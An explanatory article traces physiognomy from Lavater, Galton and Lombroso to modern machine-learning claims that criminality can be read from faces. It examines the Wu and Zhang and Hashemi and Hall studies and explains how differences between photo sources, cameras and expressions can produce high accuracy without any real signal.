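# Predicting criminality or sexual orientation from faces with machine learning: the claims, the artefacts and why the tasks are ill-posed

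## What is physiognomic classification, and where does the idea come from?

Physiognomic classification is the use of machine learning to sort people into categories such as "criminal" or "gay" from photographs of their faces. The program that does this, called a classifier, learns from photographs already labelled with the categories and then assigns the same labels to new ones. The name comes from physiognomy, the practice of inferring character or other inner traits from bodily appearance, mainly the face.

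Physiognomic classification differs from face recognition, which matches a face to a name. In *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism*, Goldenfein (2019) uses the term "computational physiognomy" for programs that assign people attributes a camera does not record, such as sexuality, criminal propensity or IQ. Two studies brought the idea back into the news. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang reported a classifier for convicted criminals, and in 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported one for sexual orientation. Critics objected to the photographs, and some thought the question itself was ill-posed, either because the label had no settled meaning or because a face could not support the conclusion however good the model was.

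### Lavater, Galton and the born criminal

The idea is at least as old as classical Greece. *Physiognomica*, a treatise traditionally credited to followers of Aristotle, judged character partly by a person's resemblance to animals, according to a US National Library of Medicine exhibition. Johann Caspar Lavater, an 18th-century Zurich clergyman, popularised the idea in four volumes of essays. His readers included the captain of HMS Beagle. According to Alexander Todorov, a behavioural scientist writing for Chicago Booth, the captain nearly refused to take Charles Darwin on the voyage because he thought a man with Darwin's nose could not have enough energy and determination.

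The physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, Lavater's sharpest contemporary critic, worried that physiognomy would serve to justify prejudice. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (Sublime, 2024) quotes his definition of physiognomy as reading the mind from the fixed form of the body, "exclusive of all temporary signs of emotions". The definition excludes expressions such as a scowl, which matters for the modern studies because a photograph records expressions along with fixed features such as the jawline.

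The scientist Francis Galton (1909) recalled in *Composite portraits and stereoscopic maps* that Sir Edmund Du Cane, who ran Britain's prisons, asked him in the 1870s to search photographs of convicts for the facial types, "if there be any", that went with different kinds of crime. Galton averaged the faces. He hung the portraits one behind another so that the eyes lined up, then photographed each in turn on the same plate. If the plate needed eighty seconds of light, each of eight portraits got ten seconds. Features that most of the men shared came out dark and sharp, while individual quirks left almost no trace.

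Galton made composites from portraits of men convicted of murder, manslaughter or violent robbery. In *Composite Portraits* (1879), he admitted that the composites were much better looking than the men, whose "special villainous irregularities" had disappeared. In *Description of the Composites* (1883), he called the convict pictures "interesting negatively rather than positively". He had also sorted 56 portraits of women with the same disease into thin-featured and thick-featured groups, and the two composites still came out much alike. He remarked that a haphazard split would have given nearly the same result.

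Galton's null result is reasonable evidence against a single criminal face, but it is narrow because a composite shows only what most members of a group have in common. Galton thought the individual convicts looked villainous, each in a different way. If he was right, a composite would hide this, but a modern classifier might still detect it. He drew no large conclusion from the composites and went on to bring physiognomy into eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by selective breeding.

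Cesare Lombroso, an Italian physician, was sure that he had found the criminal type. In *Criminal Man*, published in 1876 and expanded over five editions, he argued that the most dangerous offenders were atavistic, meaning throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution, and that their small skulls, low foreheads, protruding jaws and jutting ears showed it. His colleague Enrico Ferri introduced the phrase "born criminal" in 1880. Lombroso often said the theory came to him in a moment of revelation over the skull of a man named Villella, but his accounts of that moment varied. Knepper (2018), in *Laughing at Lombroso*, notes that few of his contemporaries, even among his friends, thought the skull proved his theory.

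Lombroso's data were a mess. Kaufmann and Vestad (2023), in *Biology and Criminology*, report that the first edition of his book opened with the circumferences of 66 skulls, and that a later one gave the armpit temperatures of fifteen criminals, including two murderers and one swindler. From these temperatures he concluded that criminals were slightly warmer than other people. He sorted people into "normal", "criminal" and "insane" and kept adding sub-categories, but he never questioned the three main categories.

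### Why criminologists gave Lombroso up

Gibson and Rafter (2006), in the introduction to their translation of *Criminal Man*, found that Lombroso used control groups, meaning ordinary people measured in the same way, from the first edition onwards, but not systematically. People often say he had none, partly because of a translation. Nicole Rafter explains in *Cesare Lombroso and the origins of criminology* (2005) that the 1895 English version of his book on female offenders cut nearly all the material on "normal" women, who were the control group, and American textbooks went on to contradict one another about whether he had ever used one.

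Lombroso's opponents pressed him on the comparison. At a stormy congress in Paris in 1889, he proposed that a joint committee examine 100 born criminals, 100 people with criminal tendencies and 100 normal people, and he promised to retract if the groups proved identical. The study never happened. His daughter, Gina Lombroso-Ferrero (1914), wrote in *Charles Goring's The English Convict* that the committee used a pretext, saying that nobody could tell the three classes apart with absolute accuracy. That may well have been a pretext, but it was also a serious problem, because comparing born criminals with everyone else requires deciding who is a born criminal before the measuring starts.

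Charles Goring, an English prison doctor, avoided this problem by using the legal definition of "criminal" and studying convicts. With colleagues and the statistician Karl Pearson's laboratory, he gathered data on 96 traits in more than 3,000 convicts and published the results in 1913 as *The English Convict*. He compared different kinds of convict with each other and with a mix of people from outside prison, including Oxford and Cambridge students, London professors, German army recruits and the Royal Engineers. He corrected throughout for age, stature and intelligence, because all three were related to the men's appearance.

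Goring found very little relationship between physical traits and crime. Driver (1957), in *Pioneers in Criminology XIV*, reports his correlations between 37 physical traits and type of crime, on a scale from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Only six were above 0.15, and the average was 0.107, against 0.075 for pure chance. Goring also compared convicts with the outside groups on head shape, hair and eye colour, nose shape, hearing and left-handedness. The only significant difference was that the convicts had slightly smaller heads than the Engineers. He also attacked Lombroso's habit of judging by eye, showing that a composite of 30 imaginative portraits of criminals looked nothing like a composite of 30 photographs of real ones.

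Goring did, however, believe in an inborn disposition to crime. He reported a strong link between crime and "defective intelligence", and found that convicts other than fraudsters were shorter and lighter than the general population. Lombroso-Ferrero argued that if convicts differed in body and mind from law-abiding people, Goring had confirmed her father's theory and was quibbling over the word "abnormal". She was partly right about the wording, but the differences Goring conceded were in height, weight and intelligence, with hardly any in the face. He also thought the difference in stature reflected who gets convicted, because puny men were worse at escaping the police and the classes that supplied most convicts were shorter to begin with.

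Goring's tables were only one reason the theory declined. According to Gibson and Rafter, rival explanations of crime hurt Lombroso's standing more than the flaws in his data did. French critics had been arguing since 1889 for the influence of social surroundings, and American criminologists turned to sociological explanations in the 1920s and 1930s. Physiognomy as a whole lost its remaining respectability by the middle of the century, partly because of the evidence and partly because of its association with eugenics and the Holocaust.

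### Agreement and accuracy

Physiognomy is no longer an academic field, but people still judge character from faces. They form an impression of a stranger's face after about a tenth of a second, and different people tend to form the same impression. Todorov and his colleagues showed people pairs of unfamiliar American political candidates and, using only their first impressions, predicted the winners about 70 percent of the time.

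Observers can agree about a face and still be wrong about the person. To measure their accuracy, a researcher needs a record that doesn't come from looking at the face. If a hundred people agree that a man looks trustworthy, for example, the researcher could check whether he repays his debts. The election result shows that voters share a picture of what competence looks like and act on it, but not that the winners were competent. In business, Todorov reports, competent-looking chief executives get higher pay but do not necessarily do the job better.

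Even the outside record can mislead when other people's impressions helped to produce it. For instance, dominant-looking cadets reach higher military ranks, so a program that predicted rank from faces might score well simply because it had learned which faces promotion boards prefer.

Todorov's own computer models show how convincing a stereotype can look. His team describes each face as a set of numbers, asks people to rate thousands of random faces for trustworthiness or competence, and works out which changes in the numbers change the ratings. The model can then generate a face that new participants will reliably find trustworthy. It captures the raters' shared prejudice, and Todorov is explicit that it does not capture anyone's personality. Impressions also depend heavily on the particular picture. When people are shown a set of photographs of two strangers, they typically guess that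 the set contains five different people.

It is easy to blur the line between predicting how people judge a face and predicting what the person is like. After the criminality study, Wu trained a classifier on young Chinese men's impressions of women's faces, and the paper's abstract raised the possibility of predicting personality. When Undark asked about it for *Facing Facts*, Wu replied that the study concluded "NOTHING about the validity of these perceptions".

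### How a classifier learns, and how researchers score it

Left-handedness, which Lombroso listed as a sign of criminality, is a harmless example. Suppose a researcher wants to tell left-handed from right-handed people by their faces and has 1,000 photographs, 100 of them of left-handers. Each photograph has a label, the recorded category that the study treats as the true answer. The researcher labels the photographs by asking the people in them which hand they write with.

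The researcher sets aside 200 photographs as a test set and trains the program on the other 800, the training set. During training, the program repeatedly gives each photograph a score for left-handedness, compares the score with the label, and adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the error. It then scores the 200 test photographs, which it has never seen, to check that it hasn't merely memorised the training examples.

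Accuracy is the share of test photographs that the classifier labels correctly, and it means little without a baseline for comparison. If 20 of the 200 test photographs show left-handers, a program that labels every photograph "right-handed" is correct 180 times, which gives a majority-class baseline of 90 percent. A classifier with 91 percent accuracy has learned almost nothing here, but the same accuracy would be remarkable on a test set with equal numbers of each group, where the baseline is 50 percent. Researchers often build such balanced sets, although the target group's share of the public, called its base rate, may be far below one half.

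Many studies therefore report AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the classifier gives a random left-hander a higher score than a random right-hander:

AUC = P(score of a left-hander > score of a right-hander), with ties counting as half.

Suppose a classifier gives two left-handers scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three right-handers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a left-hander with a right-hander. The first left-hander outscores all three right-handers and the second outscores two, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Undark describes the sexual-orientation study as showing a computer two photographs, one of a gay person and one of a straight person, and having it guess which was which. This is easier than classifying one person at a time, because exactly one of the two is known in advance to be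 gay. An AUC of 0.83 does not mean that the classifier labels 83 percent of individuals correctly, and the AUC does not depend on the base rate.

Now suppose the researcher found the left-handers through a student club and the right-handers among the staff of an insurance firm. The left-handers are younger. A program that has learned to recognise young faces will score very well, even on the test set, because those 200 photographs came from the same club and firm. Age is then a confound, a factor that differs between the groups and can explain the result in place of the trait of interest. In a primary school, the program would classify nearly every child as left-handed. Sublime states that a trained network can be expected to work on new cases only if they resemble the ones it learned from, and the schoolchildren do not. Goring tried to deal with confounds by correcting for age and stature,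 but his corrections worked only for the factors he had thought to measure.

Some traits do show in the face. People can estimate a stranger's age at a glance, partly because ageing changes the skin. How does a trait like age differ from criminality or sexual orientation?

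## What did the studies that claimed to detect criminals from photographs do?

To represent criminals, the teams that tried to predict criminality from faces used whatever photographs the police or prisons had on file. They got photographs of everybody else from other sources. They relied on police and prison files because no document records who is a criminal in the way a birth certificate records someone's age, so they couldn't check their predictions as researchers who predict age from faces can.

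### Wu and Zhang's ID photographs

Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, presented their study as a test of physiognomy and wrote that they had expected machine learning to refute it. Psychologists had already asked people to pick out convicts from photographs, but Wu and Zhang believed they were the first to use a computer for this. They chose criminals because they thought a criminal must have "a host of abnormal (outlier) personal traits", which should make criminals one of the easiest groups to recognise. They reasoned that if the classifiers failed even on this group, physiognomy could be dismissed. A failure would indeed have counted heavily against physiognomy, but a success would not have been equally strong evidence for it, because it could come from any difference between the two sets of photographs.

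Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 ID photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 with no facial hair, scars or other markings. The non-criminal set contained 1,126 photographs that a program gathered from the web. These men included waiters, construction workers, lorry drivers, doctors and professors, and about half had university degrees. The criminal set contained 730 photographs. Wanted notices published by China's Ministry of Public Security and provincial police departments provided 330, and a city police department supplied the other 400 under a confidentiality agreement. Wu and Zhang stressed that all 730 were ordinary ID photographs, not mugshots.

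"Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images" describes its criminal set inconsistently. It counts 235 men who committed violent crimes and 536 convicted of non-violent ones, which makes 771, but it gives the total as 730. The abstract says that "nearly half" of the 1,856 men were convicted criminals. The criminal set is only 39 percent of the total, and 330 of the men in it were suspects whom the police were still looking for. The arithmetic error is probably harmless. Including the suspects matters more, because the classifier was trained on labels that treated being wanted by the police as proof of guilt.

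Wu and Zhang tried to make the photographs alike. They cropped each one to the face and upper neck, removed the background, aligned the faces and shrank the images to 80 by 80 pixels. They removed the colour and adjusted each image so that its mix of light and dark tones matched the average for the collection. Finally, they smoothed out the faint traces that JPEG compression leaves. According to *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (2024), ID photographs control for camera, lighting and, at least in principle, head position, but leave an open-ended number of other possible confounds.

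### Thirteen ways to sort the faces

They trained four kinds of classifier, three of which work from measurements of the face:

- Logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.
- K-nearest neighbours (KNN) finds the training faces most similar to the new one and gives it the label that most of them have.
- A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups.
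- A convolutional neural network (CNN) starts from the pixels and learns for itself which patterns to look for. Wu and Zhang took the design of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, and retrained every layer.

The first three classifiers each used four sets of measurements in turn. The first set held the positions of landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. The second was a compressed description of the face's general appearance, the third counted small texture patterns, and the fourth combined the other three. That makes twelve combinations, or thirteen with the neural network.

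Wu and Zhang had so few photographs that a single test set would have been small, so they used 10-fold cross-validation. They split the collection into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test set. Each photograph was therefore classified by a model trained without it. They ran the whole procedure ten times for each of the thirteen combinations and averaged the results.

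The neural network did best, with an accuracy of 89.51 percent against a majority-class baseline of 60.7 percent. Its AUC was 0.954, compared with 0.930 for the support vector machine, 0.884 for KNN and 0.867 for logistic regression.

Even using only the positions of points on the face, logistic regression reached 83.7 percent accuracy, although it missed 26 percent of the criminal set and wrongly flagged 11 percent of the other men. This result is the strongest challenge to a sceptic, because the position of an eye corner carries no trace of the camera's sensor or the file format. But that position does change when a man tilts his head, and the corners of his mouth move when he changes his expression.

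Wu and Zhang tested their own result by giving the photographs random labels. Accuracy fell to about 48 percent, which is good evidence against simple memorising but cannot rule out a difference between the photo collections. They also added random noise to mask any camera traces too faint for a person to see. Noise strong enough to be visible reduced the neural network's accuracy from 89.5 to 76.9 percent and that of the best support vector machine from 89.0 to 73.1 percent. The classifiers that used only landmarks lost two to six percentage points.

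They took this as evidence that the classifiers did not depend on the camera. But on noisy images, the neural network did no better than logistic regression on landmarks, at 77.5 percent. Its lead without the noise must therefore have come from fine detail, which might have been skin texture or something about the photographs.

In another check, they took four casual photographs of each of ten male students and reported that the classifiers' outputs were consistent more than 83 percent of the time. Classifiers can be consistently wrong, and the paper does not report how many of the students the classifiers labelled as criminals.

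### Lips, eyes and the "law of normality"

To find out which parts of the face the classifiers used, Wu and Zhang ran a program that searches for the most informative parts of an image. It selected the areas around the eyes and mouth, where they found three measurements that differed between the sets. The averages below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measurement | Criminal set | Non-criminal set | Criminal set compared with the other |
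|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the upper lip | 0.5809 | 0.4855 | 19.6% larger |
| Distance between the inner corners of the eyes | 0.3887 | 0.4118 | 5.6% smaller |
| Angle at the tip of the nose between lines to the two corners of the mouth | 0.2955 | 0.3860 | 23.4% smaller |

Wu and Zhang's text gives 19.6% for the angle and 23.4% for the lip, but the averages show that these two figures are swapped.

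Wu and Zhang rescaled each measurement to run from 0 to 1. If 0 stands for the smallest value in the collection, as it usually does, an angle "23.4 percent smaller" does not have 23.4 percent fewer degrees. It is safer to compare the gap between the sets' averages with the variation within each set. For the angle, the averages are 0.09 apart, while the standard deviation (a measure of how far individuals typically lie from their group's average) is 0.14 in the criminal set and 0.11 in the other. The two sets overlap a great deal, and nobody could sort the men reliably on any one of these measurements. Two of the three measurements also involve the mouth, so the comparison relies heavily on Wu and Zhang's assurance that every man had a neutral expression.

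When Wu and Zhang merged each set of photographs into an average face, the criminal and non-criminal averages were hardly distinguishable. Galton had found the same thing and had more or less stopped there. Wu and Zhang proposed that the two groups share an average face but that criminals' faces vary more, and they called this a law of "normality" for the faces of non-criminals.

To support it, they measured how different the faces were from one another. They linked each face to the faces most like it and defined the distance between two faces as the length of the shortest route along the links. On average, the distance was largest between two criminal faces, smaller between a criminal and a non-criminal face, and smallest between two non-criminal faces. Wu and Zhang pictured the non-criminal faces as a compact core with the criminal faces spread around it.

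The ordering is less impressive than it looks, because it nearly follows from the greater spread alone. Ordinary squared distances show why. Let V be a group's spread, meaning the average squared distance of its members from the group's mean. If the two groups have the same mean, the average squared distances are:

- two criminals: 2V(criminal)
- two non-criminals: 2V(non-criminal)
- one of each: V(criminal) + V(non-criminal)

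The mixed pair always falls exactly halfway between the other two. Wu and Zhang measured distance along routes, so this won't hold exactly for their data, but the three-way ordering is still only one finding, that the criminal set was more varied. Either more varied men or more varied photographs would produce it. The difference in variety also gives a classifier little help with a man near the centre, where both groups have members.

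Wu and Zhang then divided the criminal set into four clusters and the non-criminal set into three, and generated an averaged face for each cluster. They showed the seven faces to 50 Chinese students, whose opinions about which looked criminal broadly matched the labels. Seven faces are too few to support much, and the students' agreement is better evidence of what they thought criminals look like than of anyone's ability to identify one.

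### What Wu and Zhang said they were trying to do

The reaction was fierce. Kate Crawford, an AI researcher then at Microsoft Research and New York University, called the work "literal phrenology" in The Intercept's *Troubling Study Says Artificial Intelligence Can Predict Who Will Be Criminals Based on Facial Features*. (Phrenology was the practice of reading character from the shape of the skull.)

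In May 2017, Wu and Zhang published a reply, which they attached to the paper. They declared their "strong opposition" to any practical use of the method and calculated that only 4.39 percent of the people it flagged in the general population would be criminals. They conceded that they had not controlled for social class and that treating court convictions as the ground truth, or true labels, was "a serious oversight". They said they had wanted to find out whether machines could acquire humanlike perceptions of faces.

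There is no good reason to doubt Wu and Zhang's opposition to practical use. They had not proposed in 2016 that the police adopt the method, and critics who treated the paper as a sales pitch were unfair to them. Their stated motive is harder to reconcile with what they did. A team that wants a machine to copy people's first impressions needs to collect those impressions and use them as labels, as Todorov's group does. Wu and Zhang used police records, asked how accurate the inferences were, and concluded that their classifiers could make "reliable inference on criminality". Only the small experiment with the 50 students dealt with people's impressions.

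The admission about convictions also undermined one of the paper's main selling points. In 2016 they had written that a classifier, unlike a human judge, has "absolutely no subjective baggages". Wu also told the magazine Motherboard that human bias played no part, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI. But police officers and judges had decided which men belonged in the criminal set, and the classifier learned from their decisions.

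### Mugshots and the 97 percent result

In 2020 Hashemi and Hall reported a higher accuracy, 97 percent, in the *Journal of Big Data*. They used 10,000 photographs, half of them labelled criminal, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. The photographs labelled criminal were mugshots from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the rest came from five research collections of face photographs. Hashemi and Hall kept front views with neutral expressions, cropped them to the face, converted the colour photographs to greyscale and resized everything to 128 by 128 pixels. A convolutional network reached 97 percent, and a simpler neural network scored about eight points lower.

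The criminal half included 204 women and the non-criminal half 1,273. A program that labelled every man a criminal and every woman a non-criminal would have been right about 61 percent of the time. Hashemi and Hall therefore trained their networks again on men only, and accuracy hardly changed. This is reasonable evidence that sex was not responsible for the result, though the halves also differed in many other ways.

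Hashemi and Hall wrote that they started with 8,401 mugshots and kept 5,000. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, looked up the NIST collection they believed to be the source and found that its web page lists 3,248 images of 1,573 people. They could not explain the difference. The number of people matters because a network trained and tested on photos of the same man can recognise him. The label "criminal" is also doubtful, since American police take mugshots at arrest, before any trial. Bowyer and colleagues searched the collection's README file for "criminal", "convicted" and "guilty" and found none of them.

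Hashemi and Hall recognised the most serious problem, which was that the two halves came from different sources, with different cameras, lighting and resolution. They wrote that this "might have slightly contributed" to the result, and that it would be "too ambitious" to claim that the accuracy would easily carry over to other photographs. Yet they also called the 97 percent "a clear indicator" that a program can tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the effect of the different sources really was slight, and they did not measure it. They had limited the study to technical questions and urged "caution and suspicion" about practical uses. They later withdrew the paper because, according to the retraction notice, they had not sought approval from an ethics committee.

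Researchers still used this design after the withdrawal. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Neural Networks for Criminal Propensity Detection through Facial Features Analysis*, Alshahrani, Albarakati and colleagues (2024) took criminal faces from Illinois prison photographs and non-criminal faces from a separate research database. They divided the faces in 500 labelled images into regions such as the ear, nose and mouth, and reported 93 percent accuracy.

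The figure is unusual because the network had to identify the part of the face as well as decide whether it belonged to a criminal. In one training run, it misclassified a fifth of the images of criminals' mouths and chins as criminals' noses. Alshahrani and colleagues also cite Bowyer and colleagues' critique as a demonstration of the method's potential, which is close to the opposite of what Bowyer and colleagues wrote. Alshahrani and colleagues mark Hashemi and Hall's article as retracted in their reference list, but report its results without mentioning the retraction.

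### The Harrisburg announcement

In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that it said could predict whether someone was likely to become a criminal. Improbable Research's *Software that predicts whether you look like, and so will be, a criminal* (2020) quotes the opening of the press release, in which the university promised "80 percent accuracy" and "no racial bias" using only a picture of a face. The team was Jonathan Korn, a doctoral student who had served in the New York police, and two professors, Nathaniel Ashby and Roozbeh Sadeghian. Their paper was titled "A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing".

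Unlike Wu and Zhang or Hashemi and Hall, this team wanted people to use its work. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric software that allegedly predicts criminals based on their face sparks industry controversy*, Ashby said the aim was to produce tools for crime prevention, law enforcement and the military that would be less affected by "implicit biases and emotional responses". He said the next step was to find "strategic partners". Korn expected the software to give police a significant advantage in preventing crime. Reducing human prejudice in policing is a good aim, but a program that learns from police records can pick up the prejudice in them.

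The university said the paper would appear in a Springer Nature book series. Springer told the BBC that it had never accepted the paper and that the series editor had rejected it after peer review (BBC, *Facial recognition to 'predict criminals' sparks row over AI bias*). By then the university had taken down its announcement and said the team was revising the paper.

Without the paper, outside readers cannot judge either of the headline claims. If four out of five faces in the test set belonged to non-criminals, software that labelled every face "non-criminal" would also be right 80 percent of the time. "No racial bias" could mean that the software makes mistakes equally often for every race, or that it flags the same share of each, and software can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. Tim Meyerhoff, a director at the biometrics company Iris ID Systems, wrote at the time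 that he was "quite curious" about the training data and the ground truth behind it, neither of which he could check from the announcement.

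## Do differences between the photo collections explain the criminality results?

A network's 97 percent accuracy on American mugshots almost certainly reflects how the researchers assembled the photographs. The 89.5 percent accuracy on Chinese ID photographs is harder to judge. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) answered some of the criticisms well. But they did not remove other differences between their two sets of photographs, and they conceded that one had probably helped their classifiers.

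The flaw in both studies is source confounding. Each label comes from a different photo collection, so a classifier can predict the label by recognising the collection. Bowyer and colleagues illustrate this with hats. If every criminal in the photographs wears a black hat and everyone else wears a white one, a classifier can score 100 percent by the hats alone and still be useless for detecting criminals. Both teams used ten-fold cross-validation, which won't expose the problem because it only tests on more photographs from the same two collections. In real photographs, the collections may also differ in ways that no person would notice.

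### Scanned prints and live faces

Hashemi and Hall's *Retraction Note* (2020) mentioned only the missing ethics approval, so the retraction did not resolve any questions about the photographs. Their processing had made the two halves of the collection look alike, but Bowyer and colleagues read the descriptions of the data and the user's guide to the mugshot set and found differences that it had not removed.

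| | "Criminal" half | "Non-criminal" half |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | One NIST mugshot set | Five other face databases |
| In front of the camera | A printed photograph | A living person |
| Camera | One model, the Kodak MegaPixel1 | Various |
| File format | PNG, which keeps all the detail | JPEG, which discards some |
| Colour | Greyscale from the start | Colour, which Hashemi and Hall converted to greyscale |

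Each difference in the table separates the two halves perfectly, so a network that detected any one of them could have scored close to 100 percent without learning anything about faces. The original image sizes also differed, although they overlapped. The smallest mugshot was 238 pixels across, and the smallest of the other pictures was 87. Hashemi and Hall therefore shrank every mugshot to reach 128 pixels but had to enlarge some of the other pictures, which blurs them.

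The camera matters because every digital sensor has small irregularities that leave a faint, fixed pattern in its pictures. Forensic examiners use this pattern to match a photograph to a camera, and some now do so with convolutional networks. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that the 97 percent result may show only that a network can recognise prints digitised with a Kodak MegaPixel1. Shrinking the images would have weakened such a fine pattern, but the network could still have used the other differences in the table.

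Hashemi and Hall displayed the output of one filter from each of their network's two convolutional layers, and the outlines of the eyebrows, pupils, nostrils and lips stood out. They took these to be the features that distinguished criminals. But such filters mostly pick out edges, and any photograph of a face has edges around the eyes and mouth. The pictures show what the early layers passed on, and the later layers could have used that output to measure how sharp or grainy the edges were.

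Computer-vision researchers had known for years that a classifier's results can reflect how its images were collected. Bowyer and colleagues cite a well-known paper by Torralba and Efros, published about a decade earlier, in which standard classifiers were surprisingly good at identifying which research dataset an image came from. They also describe a problem in kinship research, where a program has to decide whether two faces belong to, say, a father and son. One popular dataset was flawed because its makers had cropped both faces in each pair from the same photograph. Lopez and colleagues compared only the colours of the two crops, without analysing the faces, and beat a number of published kinship programs.

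### Building a "criminal" detector on purpose

Bowyer and colleagues then deliberately reproduced the flaw. They took 1,721 front-view images from the NIST mugshot set and another 1,721 from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a research collection of news photographs. They labelled the mugshots "criminal" and the news photographs "non-criminal". The images were 128 by 128 pixels, as in the original study.

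Instead of a neural network they used an older and much simpler method, the histogram of oriented gradients, which describes a picture by its edges. The method divides the image into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of ten directions within each cell. It then groups the cells into overlapping blocks of four. An image of this size has 15 rows of 15 blocks, so each face becomes a list of numbers of this length:

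15 × 15 blocks × 4 cells × 10 directions = 9,000

They trained a support vector machine on 60 percent of the images and tested it on the rest. It classified 95.86 percent of the test images correctly, making fewer than 60 mistakes in nearly 1,400 images. Hashemi and Hall's much more capable network had scored about one point higher.

Next they gave the same classifier 689 front-view faces from FERET, a research database unconnected with the other two. They expected very few, if any, of the people in it to have a criminal conviction. The classifier labelled 63 percent of the images "criminal", a higher error rate than random guessing would produce. FERET's posed portraits probably look more like mugshots than news pictures. Hashemi and Hall could easily have run the same check with any sixth face database.

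The experiment shows that a difference in source alone can produce an accuracy in the high nineties, but not that the original network relied on one. Bowyer and colleagues did not examine that network, and Labeled Faces in the Wild was not one of its five sources. Their task may also have been easier, since people often smile in news photographs and Hashemi and Hall had removed the smiling faces by hand. Bowyer and colleagues used a far cruder classifier, though, and a convolutional network is better at finding small differences.

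Bowyer and colleagues call it "infinitely more likely" that the network used only differences unrelated to facial structure. An experiment on substitute data can't support a claim that strong, but their main point doesn't depend on it. If a classifier can score 96 percent on this kind of data without any information about criminality, a score of 97 percent is no evidence that criminals have distinctive faces.

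### Wu and Zhang's defences

The Chinese photographs had a milder version of the same problem. According to Wu and Zhang, all the criminal photographs were government-issued portraits, much like those on a driving licence, while most of the others were portraits that organisations such as estate agencies and law firms had commissioned for their websites. The criminal photographs came from several police bodies and the rest from many websites, so a classifier could not have separated the two groups by recognising a single camera. This is an advantage over the mugshot study, but a classifier could still have learned to distinguish official ID photographs from company portraits.

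Wu and Zhang used the random-label test to answer critics who suspected overfitting, or memorising the training examples instead of learning a general pattern. They ran it on their own collection, with the labels shuffled, and on three more sets of 1,500 ID photographs, one of Chinese women, one of white men and one of white women. No classifier correctly identified more than 53 percent of the faces with a random "positive" label in any of these sets. They concluded that the high accuracy with the true labels "can only be explained by intrinsic separability" of the criminal and non-criminal sets.

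Wu and Zhang were right that the sets are separable, but the test cannot show what separates them. Suppose the criminals had worn black hats. After the shuffle, only half the hats would be labelled "criminal", so they would no longer predict the label and accuracy would fall to about 50 percent. The same would happen to a classifier that detected criminality from the face. Wu and Zhang also shuffled labels within the criminal set alone, again with results near chance. They do not report training a classifier to distinguish the wanted-notice photographs from the city police photographs. All of those men were labelled criminal, so a high score would have shown how much the source alone could contribute.

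Wu and Zhang found that noise a third as strong as the visible noise described earlier reduced the network's accuracy to 82.7 percent. Noise obscures the face as well as traces of the camera, so the size of the drop cannot show how much the network relied on the camera. But accuracy under the visible noise was still 77 percent, against a baseline of about 61, so some fairly coarse difference between the two sets of photographs remained after the fine detail was gone.

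The classifiers that used only landmarks held up better, and Wu and Zhang reported "no material changes" in their performance. That is true of the false alarms, which rose by less than three percentage points or fell slightly. The share of criminals that the classifiers missed changed more:

| Classifier using landmarks | Criminals missed, no noise | Criminals missed, stronger noise |
|---|---|---|
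| K-nearest neighbours | 31.5% | 38.5% |
| Logistic regression | 26.2% | 37.4% |
| Support vector machine | 26.6% | 34.3% |

Logistic regression misclassified more than a third of the criminal set, up from about a quarter. Overall accuracy only partly reflects this increase because the criminals were the smaller group. Still, all three classifiers stayed well above the baseline.

The positions of facial landmarks in a photo depend on how far the camera is from the face, although Wu and Zhang called landmarks "invariant to source cameras". A portrait taken from close up makes the nose look larger and the ears smaller than one taken from across the room, and aligning the landmarks afterwards does not fully correct this. The noise and landmark tests together make it unlikely that hidden camera traces explain the whole result, but they don't rule out that the men in the two sets held their faces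 differently or led different lives.

### Smiles and white collars

The most common alternative explanation was a difference in smiling. Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study for a 2017 course, sets it out most fully. Smiling straightens the upper lip and moves the corners of the mouth apart, which widens the angle between the lines from the nose to each corner. The non-criminal set had the wider angle and the flatter lip, as one would expect if more of those men were smiling.

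Photographs on company websites are usually chosen to flatter the person pictured, unlike those on wanted notices. Calling Bullshit also points out that in the 2016 paper's six sample photographs, the three criminals frown or scowl and the three other men smile faintly. It finds the same contrast in the averaged faces.

A smile barely changes the third measurement, the distance between the inner corners of the eyes, so it does not explain the difference there. But the averages for the two sets differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations on that measurement, compared with about 0.65 for the curve of the lip and 0.7 for the angle at the nose. This pattern fits the smile explanation well, because the two large differences are in the part of the face that a smile changes most.

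However, Wu and Zhang also compared the full spread of values, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The eye distance scored 0.30, not far below the lip at 0.32 and the angle at 0.39. The two sets therefore also differed around the eyes, in a way that barely shows in the averages, and smiling is unlikely to explain all the differences.

In their 2017 essay *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov placed the criminality studies in the history of scientific racism and argued that the models were deeply flawed. Wu and Zhang were angry about the comparison but answered the specific objections about smiles and clothes. They said they had controlled for obvious expressions such as smiling or looking sad, though not for fainter ones such as looking relaxed or strained. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the averaged non-criminal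 faces, even when prompted to look for them, and found these faces only "somewhat more relaxed" than the criminal ones. Wu and Zhang suggested that Western critics might read the same faces differently for cultural reasons.

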